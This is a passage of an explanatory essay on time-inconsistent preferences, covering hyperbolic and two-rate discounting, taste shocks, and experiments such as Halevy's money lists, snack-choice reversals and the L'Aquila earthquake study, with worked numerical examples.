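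This same-date test works only if everything that distinguishes the options happens on that date. Suppose coffee on Friday gives a pleasure of 3 but causes tiredness on Saturday with a value of −1.5, while tea gives a pleasure of 2 and has no after-effects. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 prefers tea in advance, by 1.2 to 0.9. On Friday the pleasure is immediate but the tiredness is still a day away, so coffee is worth 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 and tea is worth 2. The person switches to coffee even though the rewards haven't changed. The test also requires that the rest of the week stay as planned and that the person learn nothing new about the drinks in the meantime.

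### Measuring the weights while tastes change

If changed tastes alter comparisons between outcomes on the same date, and discounting alters comparisons between dates, we should be able to measure the two separately. Webb shows how to do this when the discount weights depend only on delay and the utility function depends on when the person evaluates the outcomes but not on when they receive them.

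The method is to compare periods of time instead of outcomes. The questioner picks a good outcome and a baseline outcome, as the person ranks them now, and asks whether the person would rather have the improvement for, for example, the next three months or for six months starting in a year. Because the improvement is the same size in both cases, the answer depends only on how much weight each period has. If the person's tastes later change, the questioner picks a new good outcome and a new baseline and asks about periods at the same delays. Webb also allows comparisons in which the background to the improvement differs between the two options, as long as the person starts out indifferent between them.

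Time tradeoff invariance, as Webb calls it, means that the answers about periods always depend on delay alone. This condition and some basic ones, such as complete and transitive preferences, all hold exactly when one set of delay weights and a changing utility function can represent the person's choices. The weights are then unique, and the utility function on each date is unique up to its zero point and unit.

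This is compatible with the previous translation, which let us replace any delay weights with exponential ones. R* depends on how far off the outcome is, while Webb assumes that someone who values a park at 8 today values it at 8 for every delivery date. This assumption rules out R* and makes the weights unique. It is reasonable for a minister who has a fixed opinion of parks, but less obviously so for a person facing a workout, whose dread may grow as the hour approaches. The two descriptions differ on whether such dread is part of the reward, and Webb's assumption excludes it from the start.

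Webb applies the result to governments. The United States currently recommends a constant discount rate of 2% a year for public projects. The United Kingdom uses 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for delays of 31 to 75 years and 2.5% beyond that. Successive American officials may disagree about whether a road is better than a park, but under a constant rate they must agree on which future period is more important. Successive British officials can disagree about that too, because the rate that applies to a given period changes as it gets closer.

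In this framework, if the weights depend only on delay, any failure of time invariance must come from a change in the utility function, meaning a change in tastes. But Gan and colleagues' agent violates time invariance even though its rewards never change. A researcher who applied Webb's test without checking whether the weights depend only on delay would mistake that agent's growing impatience for a change in taste.

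### Two rewards that fade at different rates

The tea drinker's reversal rules out a single discount function applied to a fixed reward. It does not prove that the person's values changed, because the person might have several rewards and discount them at different rates. In *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, Stuart Armstrong describes an agent that discounts both a short-term and a long-term reward exponentially, but discounts the short-term reward much faster. The agent therefore pursues short-term pleasures only when they are close. Armstrong says sex, drugs and food often work like this.

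Suppose a person can spend an evening at a party, which gives a short-term reward of 2, or studying, which gives a long-term reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.7 a day for the short-term reward and 0.95 a day for the long-term one.

| Days until the evening | Party (2 × 0.7^k) | Study (1 × 0.95^k) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.77 | study |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.81 | study |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.86 | study |
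| 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | party |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.95 | party |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | party |

The values are equal when 2 × 0.7^k = 0.95^k, so k = ln 2/ln(0.95/0.7), or about 2.3 days. The person plans to study until that point, then plans to go to the party instead. Both options are for the same evening, and neither reward has changed.

Each reward is discounted at a constant exponential rate, so either one alone would produce consistent plans. Each passing day multiplies the value of the party by 1/0.7, or 1.43, and the value of studying by 1/0.95, or 1.05. Because the two rates differ, the party gains on studying by about 36% a day.

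Economists have studied the same idea as non-unitary discounting. Hori and Futagami (2019), in *A Non-unitary Discount Rate Model*, let people discount consumption and leisure at different rates and found that this made their preferences time-inconsistent. Ohdoi and Futagami (2019), in *Welfare Implications of Non-unitary Time Discounting*, give the example of a boy whose father offers him $20 to mow the yard tomorrow instead of playing football. He agrees, but the next day he no longer thinks $20 is enough. Suppose the money is worth 8 to him, with a daily discount factor of 0.95, and the football is worth 10, with a factor of 0.7. A day ahead, he values the money at 7.6 and the football at 7, but on the day he values them at 8 and 10.

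Ohdoi and Futagami also give a formula for how the trade-off changes. If δ_x and δ_c are the discount factors for two goods, the value of the first relative to the second, judged k periods in advance, is (δ_x/δ_c)^k times its relative value on the day. With a common discount function, this multiplier is always 1, so the relative value doesn't change as the day approaches. Even without a complete reversal, an experimenter has evidence against a common discount function with fixed rewards if the boy asks for steadily more to give up Saturday's football as Saturday approaches. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting instead changes the trade-off between the same good on two different dates.

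In the extreme case, one of the discount factors is 0. Ohdoi and Futagami relate this to the "temptation goods" of the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Sendhil Mullainathan, which people do not value at all until it is time to consume them. Then it hardly matters whether we say that the boy discounts tomorrow's football completely or that he doesn't value football until he can play it.

Armstrong's model also fits the general formula. With the common weight 0.95^(s−t), the reward for an outcome is its long-term reward plus its short-term reward multiplied by (0.7/0.95)^(s−t). No common discount function could replace this changed reward function, because the multiplier applies to only one part of the reward. The preferences are time-invariant because they depend only on delay, but they are neither stationary nor time-consistent. Hyperbolic discounting has the same properties, although both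 discount rates in Armstrong's model are exponential.

The resemblance can be very close. Suppose an outcome gives equal amounts of both rewards. Its weight at delay k is the average of 0.7^k and 0.95^k, which drops by 17.5% in the first period but by only about 6% between delays 10 and 11. Someone who asked only about such outcomes would conclude that the person had a single discount function that was steep at first and flatter later. They would find exponential discounting if they asked instead about outcomes that gave only the long-term reward. If money gives only that reward, a person could answer all of Halevy's questions about $100 and $110 consistently and still abandon every plan to study.

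A commenter on *A hypothesis concerning discounting* (abramdemski, 2012) makes the same point, that it becomes difficult to infer values from choices when changes "follow different patterns for different things". Asking about a future choice can still help. Suppose the tea drinker has switched to coffee on Friday afternoon, and we ask what they want next Friday. If they have come to like coffee better, they will choose coffee again. If coffee provides a fast-fading reward and tea a slow-fading one, they will choose coffee today and tea next week. Their answer lets us distinguish two discount rates from a lasting change of taste, but not from a taste for coffee that comes and goes each Friday.

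### Why a clock does not reproduce the inconsistency

An ordinary Markov decision process with a standard exponential discount factor cannot represent a time-inconsistent person, even if a clock is added to the state. The clock lets rewards depend on when they are received, but this does not cause preference reversals.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, has an example that makes the difference clear. Every day an agent can work, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, or play, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Adding up the discounted rewards gives these values:

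- always play: 1.00
- always work: 3.00
- play today, then always work: 3.20
- play for two days, then always work: 3.18

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But the next day the agent does the same calculation and gets the same answer, so it plays every day and ends up with the worst of the four outcomes.

Now suppose the state includes a clock that starts on day 0, and the common discount factor is 0.9. To match the day-0 values, the reward for work must be 0.3 every day, and the reward for play must be 0.5 × (0.5/0.9)^n on day n, which is 0.5 on day 0, 0.278 on day 1 and 0.154 on day 2. The reward for play is higher than the reward for work on day 0 and lower on every later day, so the agent plays once and then works forever, as planned. Pitis proposes a more general remedy, in which the state records how much each objective has been discounted so far. When the discount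 factors are constant, a count of the days is enough.

So making the reward depend on the clock removes the procrastination instead of describing it. To describe it, the reward for playing on day 1 would have to be 0.278 when the agent evaluates the plan on day 0 and 0.5 when it does so on day 1. But a reward that depends only on the state and the clock has a single value for playing on day 1, because the clock reads "day 1" when the agent plays, whenever it made the plan. The reward would also have to depend on the evaluation date, which is not a fact about the situation in which the reward arrives.

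The post by abramdemski describes the same repair for hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent that could rewrite itself would anchor its discount curve to one point in time. Armstrong likewise lists freezing the reward as one of several ways to resolve the two-reward agent's inconsistency.

The procrastinator's actions are much easier to reproduce than its preferences. It plays every day, and so does a consistent agent with a single discount factor and rewards of 0.5 for play and 0.3 for work. The two differ only in that the procrastinator keeps planning to work tomorrow. An observer who never learned of the plan would conclude that the procrastinator likes play better than work.

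The same can happen when an agent's behaviour is more varied. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* sets out conditions under which naive and sophisticated consumers with changing tastes make the same choices, and an unchanging utility function explains those choices equally well. Hori, Futagami and Morimoto (2021), in *Time-inconsistent discounting and the Friedman rule*, compare three versions of a simple model of an economy, in which people discount exponentially, discount hyperbolically, or discount consumption and leisure at different rates. The three versions are observationally equivalent but have different implications for policy. They examine in particular whether the Friedman rule, which keeps the nominal interest rate at zero, is optimal. A same-date test might distinguish the third version from the other two, but it would require people's advance rankings of consumption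 and leisure on a given day, which are not in records of what they eventually bought and how long they worked.

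## Do people reverse their choices because of discounting or because their preferences change?

A person who plans to wait for $110 and later takes $100 may have had the same hyperbolic discount function all along. Alternatively, their discount function or their rewards may have changed after they made the plan. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to question the same person on both dates, but most experimenters ask all their questions in a single session. The few who have gone back weeks later found that many people change their minds about money, but usually not in the way a fixed discount function would predict.

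### Halevy's experiment

Halevy gave first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia a list of 12 choices. On each line they chose between $100 now and another amount in a week, which rose from $99 on the first line to $110 on the last. The line where a student switches to the later payment shows how much money it takes to make them wait. Each student filled in three of these lists, which gave three switching points:

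- A: in week 0, between $100 now and an amount in week 1
- B: in week 0, between $100 in week 4 and an amount in week 5
- C: in week 4, between $100 now and an amount in week 5

Stationary choices give A = B, time-invariant choices give A = C, and time-consistent choices give B = C. Switching points reveal more than a single choice between $100 and $110, because someone who always picks the $110 might have accepted $102 on one date and required at least $108 on another. The students also filled in three lists for $10, with the later payment rising in steps of ten cents.

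Halevy ran the experiment in weekly tutorials, so no one had to make an extra trip to collect a later payment. In the main experiment, in 2010, the students knew they would choose again in week 4, and that a coin toss would then decide whether list B or list C counted. They could not look at their earlier answers. Some students might have repeated an answer just to avoid the gamble. In a second experiment in 2013, with a gap of five weeks instead of four, Halevy therefore did not tell the students they would choose again, and paid them only according to list C.

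Halevy analysed 117 students from the first experiment and 59 from the second, leaving out those who missed the later session, switched back and forth within a list or always took the later payment. Because the lists move in steps, a student with unchanged preferences might switch one line earlier or later the second time. Halevy therefore classified everyone twice, first counting switching points as equal only if they were identical, then also if they were one line apart. Each cell below gives the number of students in the 2010 experiment, followed by the number in 2013.

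| Equal switching points | Properties satisfied | $100, identical | $100, within $1 | $10, identical | $10, within 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | all three | 41 and 22 | 56 and 27 | 43 and 24 | 62 and 35 |
| A and C only | time invariance only | 12 and 6 | 11 and 7 | 8 and 6 | 10 and 5 |
| A and B only | stationarity only | 25 and 12 | 24 and 10 | 32 and 11 | 27 and 10 |
| B and C only | time consistency only | 15 and 3 | 14 and 6 | 19 and 5 | 13 and 4 |
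| none | none | 24 and 16 | 12 and 9 | 15 and 13 | 5 and 5 |

Halevy reports that at least half of the students were time-consistent. For the $100 lists, this is true only if switching points within $1 of each other count as equal, which gives 60% in 2010 and 56% in 2013. If they have to be identical, the shares are 48% and 42%. Of the students who were consistent in 2010, about three-quarters also had stationary preferences. The others violated stationarity but kept to their choices, like the hyperbolic discounter whose c shrinks as the calendar advances.

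Halevy puts the share of inconsistent students who had stationary preferences at about half. That matches the 2010 results for $100 under the looser rule (24 of 47), but the share was 41% under the strict rule, and 35% to 38% in 2013. Even at the lower figures, a test for stationarity alone would miss more than a third of the inconsistent students, because their choices in week 0 gave no sign that they would change their minds.

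Someone with a fixed hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discount function should appear in the second row of the table. Under the strict rule, 12 students were in that row in 2010, but 9 of them were more patient about the immediate payment than about the distant one, which is the opposite of present bias. That leaves 3 of 117 students, compared with 5 of 59 in 2013. These numbers are probably too low, because a hyperbolic discounter who answers a little carelessly would fall into the bottom row. But carelessness would also move consistent people out of the top row, which is still the largest.

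On average, the students became less patient during the term. In 2010 they needed $103.68 to give up an immediate $100 in week 0 and $104.92 in week 4. Lack of cash may explain part of this. Twenty-five students took the immediate $100 on every line of list A or list C, even when they could have had $110 a week later. They included 18 of the 37 students who became less patient between lists B and C. Without the 25, the share of time-consistent students rises from 48% to 55%, but 15 of the remaining 92 still had stationary preferences and changed their minds.

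The pattern also appeared in a smaller trial that Halevy ran in 2009, for $10 only. According to Halevy's *Supplement to "Time Consistency"* (2015), 35 of the 58 students made inconsistent choices, and 15 of those 35 had stationary preferences.

### A new discount factor or a new reward curve

These results make it unlikely that a single fixed discount function explains most of the reversals, but we can't tell from them what changed. Suppose a student switches at $103 on both lists in week 0, and at $106 in week 4. If her reward is proportional to the money, her weekly discount factor has fallen from 0.971 (100/103) to 0.943 (100/106).

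Now suppose that her discount factor is still 0.971, but the reward she gets from x dollars has changed from x to √x, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. In week 4 she is indifferent between $100 now and y dollars in a week when

√100 = 0.971 × √y,

which gives y = 100 × 1.03², or about $106. Her choices are the same as if she had become more impatient. The $10 list doesn't help either, because she would switch at about $10.60 under both explanations.

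The same-date test that worked for tea and coffee can't detect a change in values when the only outcome is money, because everyone prefers $110 to $100 on the same day both before and after the change. Halevy did not ask about gambles, but a researcher could ask about ones that pay out on a single date, since someone with the reward √x dislikes risk more than someone with the reward x.

The student may also have received an unexpected bill in week 3. In that case, neither her discounting nor her values have changed, and she would have planned to take the $100 if she had known about the bill in week 0. Strotz assumed there were no such surprises, but an experimenter who waits four weeks can't assume that.

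### Following people in Nigeria and by email

Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, asked Halevy's three questions in a very different setting, rural Nigeria. They gave 240 adults from farming households ten vouchers each to divide between two dates a month apart. A voucher was worth 200 naira on the later date and between 100 and 200 on the earlier one, and the largest possible payout equalled about three days' work. In April 2012, people made one division between the next day and a month after that, and another between dates two and three months away. Two months later, interviewers returned unexpectedly, showed people their decision about the second pair of dates and let them revise it.

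| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Violated neither stationarity nor time consistency | 37.1% |
| Violated stationarity only | 19.2% |
| Violated time consistency only | 19.6% |
| Violated both | 24.2% |

These shares are close to those for Halevy's students, although the two groups had little in common. Nearly half of the people who revised their decision had stationary preferences. A hyperbolic discounter should violate both properties in the direction of present bias, but only 10.4% of participants did. However, the earliest payment came a day after the decision, so the experiment could have missed people who give extra weight only to the present day.

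Janssens and colleagues had also interviewed these households about their finances every week, so they could check whether a shortage of money explained the revisions. They reason that if a farmer who cannot borrow knows in April that harvest costs will leave her short in June, she will ask for more of the June money early and stick to that decision. Her choices violate stationarity but not time consistency. If she does not foresee the shortage, her April choices will look stationary, but she will revise them in June.

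The surprised farmer's pattern was more common among people under financial strain. Of those who had poor access to informal credit and had lost more than 80% of their wealth between the two rounds, 47% violated only time consistency and did so by becoming less patient, compared with 18% of everyone else. For the farmer who foresees the shortage, the differences were in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

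In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) expected to find hyperbolic discounting but did not. On four consecutive Tuesdays, 128 people chose by email between pairs of payments such as £20 within a day and £21 in a week, and they answered again about the more distant pairs as the payment dates approached. On the first Tuesday, 47% took the sooner payment when it was immediate, compared with 38% or 39% for the later pairs. An experimenter who stopped there would have reported present bias. But when the later pairs became immediate, only 37% to 41% took the sooner payment. Between their first and last answers about the same pair, people switched to the sooner payment 44 times and to the later one 42 times.

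In a second experiment, 201 Americans chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five weeks. Three weeks later, they got an unexpected chance to choose again, with the $20 now arriving within the hour and the $21 in two weeks. Nineteen people switched to the smaller certificate and 20 switched to the larger one. Of the 66 who had planned to wait for the $21, 47 did wait. If we treat the certificates as rewards enjoyed on arrival, those 47 must have valued a reward two weeks away at no less than 20/21, or about 0.95, of its immediate value.

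Read and colleagues also asked people to explain their choices. One woman who had switched to the $20 had just given notice at her job and felt short of money. Another participant had realised that her husband's birthday was coming up. Like the student with the bill, they were responding to new information.

Other researchers had found strong shifts, but in opposite directions. In 1983, George Ainslie and Varda Haendel offered 23 patients in a substance abuse programme a sum of money on Friday or 25% more on Monday. When the patients could revise their choice on Friday, they switched to the sooner payment 26 times and to the later one 4 times. In a similar experiment by Serdar Sayman and Ayşe Öncüler, 38 business students switched to the sooner payment 29 times and to the later one 66 times. Read and colleagues suspect that the participants influenced each other, since both groups met daily.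 Patients might encourage each other to have money for the weekend, while business students might talk each other into the option with the higher return. This is a guess, but a discount function shared by everyone could not explain both results.

### Why the date of a payment is a poor guide to the date of enjoyment

People discount the enjoyment money buys, which rarely comes at the moment the money arrives. Suppose someone with $500 in the bank is offered $100 today or $110 next week. However impatient she is, she can choose the $110, withdraw $100 for dinner tonight, and be $10 better off next week. A strongly present-biased person with savings should therefore look patient in a money experiment, while someone with no savings or credit may look impatient because the rent is due. In both cases the choice reflects the person's finances more than their discount function.

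If this objection is right, experimenters should find more present bias for outcomes people cannot save or borrow, such as effort, than for money. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found clear present bias when people divided tedious tasks between dates, but little when they divided money. Halevy questions the comparison because people made their first decisions about effort in a laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed along with the date.

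Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) suggest in *How soon is now?* that money experiments may also find so little present bias because the payments are not immediate enough. They asked 494 people in Nairobi to divide sums of money between earlier and later dates, and paid them in mobile money that they could exchange for cash at a shop across the street. When same-day payments arrived as people left the session, the estimated β was between 0.90 and 0.92. When they arrived a few hours later, at the end of the working day, the present bias nearly disappeared, and people discounted later payments by less than 1% relative to same-day ones.

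These participants did not treat the experiment as an investment either. Most of those with substantial savings sometimes took part of the money early, even when waiting offered a far higher return than they could get elsewhere. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found no significant link between a shortage of cash and people's estimated time preferences. The objection to using money in these experiments is therefore weaker in Nairobi than it would be among people who move money freely between accounts. However, each person made the choices used to estimate β in one session, so the estimate measures a violation of stationarity, not of time consistency.

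In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) asked workers twice to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the workday and again when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the worker's decision was certain to take effect than when it might not. Many experimenters carry out only one randomly chosen decision, which saves money but may hide some of the present bias they want to measure.

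Effort has another advantage over money. If a worker comes to mind each minute of a task twice as much, whether it falls today or next week, the best division of a fixed amount of work stays the same. If the worker instead moves work from today to next week, today's minutes must have gained weight relative to next week's, so a general change in how much the worker dislikes the task can't explain the move. But, as with the gym-goer, we still can't tell whether the worker discounts next week by β or minds today's work 1/β times as much. A temporary cause, such as a bad night's sleep, could also explain the shift.

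Food produces some of the most one-sided reversals. In a snack experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, almost everyone who changed their mind had planned to eat fruit and then took junk food. Discounting can explain this if the pleasure of junk food is immediate and its drawbacks come later. But Read and colleagues point out that this timing is an assumption, since the experimenters observed only the change of choice. They compare the reversal to someone repeatedly booking a table at a Thai restaurant and then going to a Greek one. Calling that hyperbolic discounting would require evidence that Greek food brings its pleasures sooner and that Thai food is better overall.

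The smell of food can also increase desire for it, regardless of how soon the food will be ready. Read and colleagues describe someone who would choose fruit over bacon in an odourless room, but changes their mind when the smell of frying bacon comes in, even if the bacon will take longer to prepare. We can usually have food soon if we can smell it, so it is easy to attribute the effect of the smell to the short delay.

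In a 1984 study that researchers often cite as evidence of hyperbolic discounting, many women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia asked for it once labour became painful. Read and colleagues note that nearly all the women who changed their minds were having their first child. Women who had given birth before mostly kept to their plans. If steep discounting of future pain were the main cause, experienced mothers should have changed their minds as well. It seems more likely that the first-time mothers had underestimated the pain.

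### An earthquake and the weight of next year

None of these experiments shows whether the discount function itself changes. Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026), in *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, looked for such a change after an earthquake struck the Italian city of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. In two survey waves before the earthquake and two after, the Bank of Italy asked a panel of households to imagine winning a lottery prize equal to their yearly income, payable in a year, and to say what percentage of it they would give up to have the rest immediately. The Bank also recorded what the households earned, spent and saved.

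People who have lost money also give impatient answers to such questions, so the answers alone can't show that discounting has changed. Molnar and colleagues therefore compared them with what the households spent. If people give less weight to the future, their spending should rise as their stated patience falls. If they have become poorer instead, their spending should fall or stay the same. The test works only for people who have enough cash to spend more if they want to, so the researchers left households living from payday to payday out of the spending estimates.

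The researchers studied households in places where the earthquake was felt but caused no damage. These households had no repairs to pay for and received no reconstruction aid. The researchers compared them with households in the rest of Italy that had felt nothing, and separately with unshaken households within 125 kilometres of the epicentre. Some places that close were not shaken because the shaking spread unevenly through the local geology. After the earthquake, incomes changed similarly in the shaken and nearby unshaken households, so a regional slump should have affected both groups equally.

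Before the earthquake, stated patience averaged about 92 on a scale where 100 means no discounting of a prize a year away. It then fell by about 5.5 points in the shaken places relative to the rest of Italy, and by about 6.4 relative to the nearer group. People interviewed within weeks already gave less patient answers, and the difference remained in the last of the four waves. At a given income, households in the shaken places also spent about €2,100 (11%) more a year on non-durable goods and services, and they saved less for seven years.

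A more curved reward function could have produced the same answers to the lottery question, as it could for the student who switched at $106. A person whose reward is proportional to money and whose discount factor is 0.92 would give up 8% of the prize to have it now. If their reward function changed to √x and their discount factor stayed the same, they would give up about 15%, because 0.92² is about 0.85. Their stated patience would fall from 92 to 85 although their discounting had not changed.

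Molnar and colleagues could check this because the survey also included questions about risk. Every wave had a question about the mix of risk and return people preferred in their investments, and in 2010 there was another about how much they would stake on a coin toss that would either double their money or lose half of it. The researchers used the answers to estimate how curved each person's reward function was in each wave, then recalculated their patience accordingly. Patience still fell, though by less. Risk aversion rose after the earthquake but returned to its earlier level within two waves, while savings stayed low for much longer.

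Molnar and colleagues think stress explains the fall in patience better than fear of an early death does, since patience fell most among people over 70 and people already in poor health. Fear of an early death would also make people discount the future more, but to account for a fall of five points, a 40-year-old would have had to expect 21 more years of life instead of 42.

The evidence on spending is weaker than the evidence on patience. The researchers repeatedly reassigned the earthquake to other municipalities at random and checked how often a difference as large as the real one appeared. This happened only 1% of the time for stated patience, but 41% of the time for spending relative to the nearer group. The test also shows only the direction of a change in discounting, not its size. The lottery question covers a single delay of one year, so it cannot distinguish a lower δ from a lower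 β.

The test separates impatience from poverty, but it relies on the assumption that people's enjoyment of spending hasn't changed. After the earthquake, a household might have the same discount factor as before but value present enjoyment more. Like a household that had become more impatient, it would give up more of the prize to have the money now, spend more, and save less. In a choice between this year and next, lowering the weight on next year from 0.92 to 0.865 has the same effect as valuing everything this year about 6% more.

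## Can random changes of taste explain the same reversals?

Most people know they will be hungrier on some days and busier in some weeks, but not which ones. Economists use the term "taste shock" for a random change in an option's value that a person learns of only shortly before choosing. An unexpected bill that might upset a plan in a money experiment is a surprise, but a person can know exactly how likely each taste shock is and allow for it when planning. She can still change her choice later, usually in the same direction, even if she discounts exponentially and her values are the same on both dates.

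The best-known case is the snack experiment in *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998). Participants chose a snack for the following week and, when the time came, were unexpectedly allowed to choose again. About 50% chose a healthy snack in advance, but only about 20% did so on the day. *Making snack food choices* (Medical Xpress, 2008) reports a milder version of this pattern in a Dutch study. About half of the participants said they would pick an apple or a banana over a candy bar or a waffle. A week later 27% switched to the candy bar or waffle, while over 90% of those who had intended to eat something unhealthy did so.

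### Fruit on one day in five

Researchers have often taken such one-sided switching as proof of time-inconsistent preferences. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that a consistent person could switch in the same way. Suppose that on 80% of days a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of reward. On the other 20% she has overeaten and prefers the healthy snack by 5. A week ahead, she doesn't know which kind of day it will be, so the healthy snack's expected advantage is

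0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2.

She therefore orders fruit. If she can choose again on the day, she switches to the unhealthy snack four times out of five. She ordered the fruit as insurance against the bad days, and on the day she knows whether she needs it. Her earlier self would have made the same choice with that knowledge, so the two selves don't disagree.

To match the experiment, Strack and Taubinsky suppose that 38% of people are in this position, while the other 62% have the same tastes but know a week ahead how they will feel. The share ordering fruit in advance is then 38% plus a fifth of 62%, or about 50%. On the day, 20% want fruit, so about 30% of people switch from healthy to unhealthy and nobody switches the other way.

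The argument doesn't need a preference five times as strong on the rare days, which may seem contrived. If a person will want fruit with probability p, ordering fruit makes sense whenever its advantage on those days is more than (1 − p)/p times the unhealthy snack's advantage on the others. For p = 0.2, the ratio of these advantages must exceed 4. Suppose instead that half of the participants always prefer the unhealthy snack, and that the other half order fruit and still want it 40% of the time. Overall, 50% again order fruit and 20% still want it, but the ratio only has to exceed 1.5.

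The shocks can even be symmetric. In an earlier draft, Strack and Taubinsky describe a person who values fruit 1 more than an unhealthy snack on average, with a shock that adds or subtracts 2 from this difference with equal probability. She always plans to eat fruit and changes her mind half the time. If half the population is like her and the other half always prefers the unhealthy snack, the share choosing fruit falls from 50% when people plan to 25% when they eat.

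Both snacks arrive on the same day, as the tea and coffee did, but the same-date test doesn't apply because she has since learned how hungry she is.

### What would rule out a consistent planner

Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem covers much more than snacks. It considers an observer who knows how a person ranks some options in advance, every ranking the person might have on the day, and how often each of those rankings occurs. No real experimenter knows this much. The theorem also assumes that the options lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do this week, and that the person's preferences on the day are single-peaked. This means the person has a favourite share, and moving further from it in either direction is always worse. A choice between only two options always satisfies this condition.

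Strack and Taubinsky prove that, under these conditions, the observer can reject time consistency only if there are two options that the person always ranks one way in advance and the opposite way on the day. (If the observer knows only part of the advance ranking, the contradiction can also arise through a chain of comparisons.) To reject consistency in the snack experiment, everyone who had planned to eat fruit would have to take the unhealthy snack. Someone who plans to do half of a job this week would have to do less than half every time, or more than half every time.

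The theorem doesn't use how often the person switches, because choices reveal which option she prefers but not by how much. If she still wants fruit one time in a hundred, a consistent planner would order it if its advantage on that one day was more than 99 times the unhealthy snack's advantage on the others. An advantage that large is hard to believe, but the choices alone can't rule it out. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment in which people revised their choices starkly enough to meet the theorem's condition.

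When preferences are not single-peaked, an inconsistency can be harder to see. Strack and Taubinsky construct a case with six options, which a person ranks in advance from 1 (worst) to 6 (best). On the day she has one of two rankings, and no pair of options is reversed in both. But under both rankings she prefers a random draw from options 1, 3 and 5 to one from options 2, 4 and 6, while in advance she prefers the opposite, so she cannot be consistent. In general, an observer has to look for reversals between lotteries as well as between single options.

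The same data can't establish that someone is consistent either. Strack and Taubinsky point out that if the ranking on the day sometimes differs from the advance ranking, a time-inconsistent person could also have produced the data.

### How the timing of news changes the estimate of β

Many experimenters want to estimate β as well as test for inconsistency, and estimating β requires an assumption about when people learn of their taste shocks. In one of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person divides a sum of money between two months. Her reward from spending a share x in a month is log x times her need for money that month. Her need averages 1 in both months. In advance, she plans to spend half the money in each month. When the first month begins, she spends 5/7 of it with probability 1/2 and 1/3 of it otherwise, so on average she spends slightly more than she planned.

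A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with δ = 1 sets the ratio of this month's spending to next month's equal to

need this month / (β × expected need next month).

The observed ratios are 2.5 and 0.5. If she has just learned this month's need and nothing new about next month's, this month's need must be either 2.5β or 0.5β. These average 1.5β, and the average need is 1, so β must be 2/3. If instead she already knew this month's need and has just learned next month's, β times next month's need is either 0.4 or 2. These average 1.2, so β is 1.2.

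| What she learns at the start of the first month | Implied β |
|---|---|
| Her need this month | 0.67 |
| Her need next month | 1.20 |
| Both needs, which are either 1.25 and 0.5 or 0.75 and 1.5 | 1.00 |

The same spending is therefore compatible with present bias, future bias, or consistent preferences. In the third row, she might know that a large expense is coming but not in which month.

The problem is just as bad with numbers like those in real experiments. Strack and Taubinsky consider someone who plans to do half of a task in the first of two periods but then does 45% on average, which is roughly what Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found in an experiment on tedious tasks. The usual estimation method assumes that the shocks in the two periods are independent, follow the same distribution, and become known together. It gives a β of 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how fast effort becomes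 more unpleasant. Other assumptions fit the same data perfectly and give values from 0.15 to 8.17. The most extreme values require shocks that carry over from one period to the next in a particular way, but without those cases the range is still 0.41 to 1.11.

### Pricing the snacks

The observer doesn't know how strong the person's preferences are, and one remedy is to ask for prices. Strack and Taubinsky imagine repeating the snack experiment and asking people, both in advance and on the day, how much money they would give up to have the snack they prefer. The money would be due at a later date in both cases, so discounting would affect it equally.

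Suppose that, choosing in advance, a person would pay $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. On average, the healthy snack is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to her on the day. A consistent person would pay this average in advance, so her $1 shows that she is inconsistent. The healthy snack's relative value fell by 80 cents as the moment approached. Without the dollar amounts, her choices of snack would look exactly like those of the consistent planner who ordered fruit as insurance.

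Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this idea in an experiment, asking people how much work they would do at various rates of pay. The pay always came later. When someone decides in advance, both the effort and the pay are in the future, so β applies to both and cancels out. When she decides on the day, β applies only to the pay, so she asks for 1/β times as much on average. With β = 0.8, someone who would ask for $8 in advance asks for $10 on the day. She may ask for more on a tiring day and less on an easy one, but these differences average out.

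The method works only if taste shocks don't affect the value of the second good, and if the observer knows how that value grows with the amount. The observer can reasonably assume that value is proportional to the amount for small sums of money, but not for large ones, especially if the person might run short of cash between the two decisions. The second good doesn't have to be money. Strack and Taubinsky suggest work due in a year, because people are unlikely to learn anything this week that changes how much they will mind it then.

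In the experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, the second good was work a week later, and a person might well learn on the day that next week will be busy. If shocks can affect both goods, β could lie anywhere between the lowest and highest values estimated for individual participants. Strack and Taubinsky find a range of 0.66 to 1.12 even after leaving out the most extreme 20% of the estimates.

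Prices can separate inconsistency from taste shocks, but, as with the gym-goer, they don't show whether the inconsistency comes from the worker's discounting or her rewards. She may also have mispredicted her own tastes. Strack and Taubinsky assume that a consistent planner knows the true odds of each kind of day, so someone with the wrong odds fails the test even if her preferences are consistent. Such mistakes are likely with food. *Predicting Hunger* reports that people's appetite when they chose in advance affected what they ordered for the following week, although only their appetite that week should have mattered.

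### Waiting for an easy day

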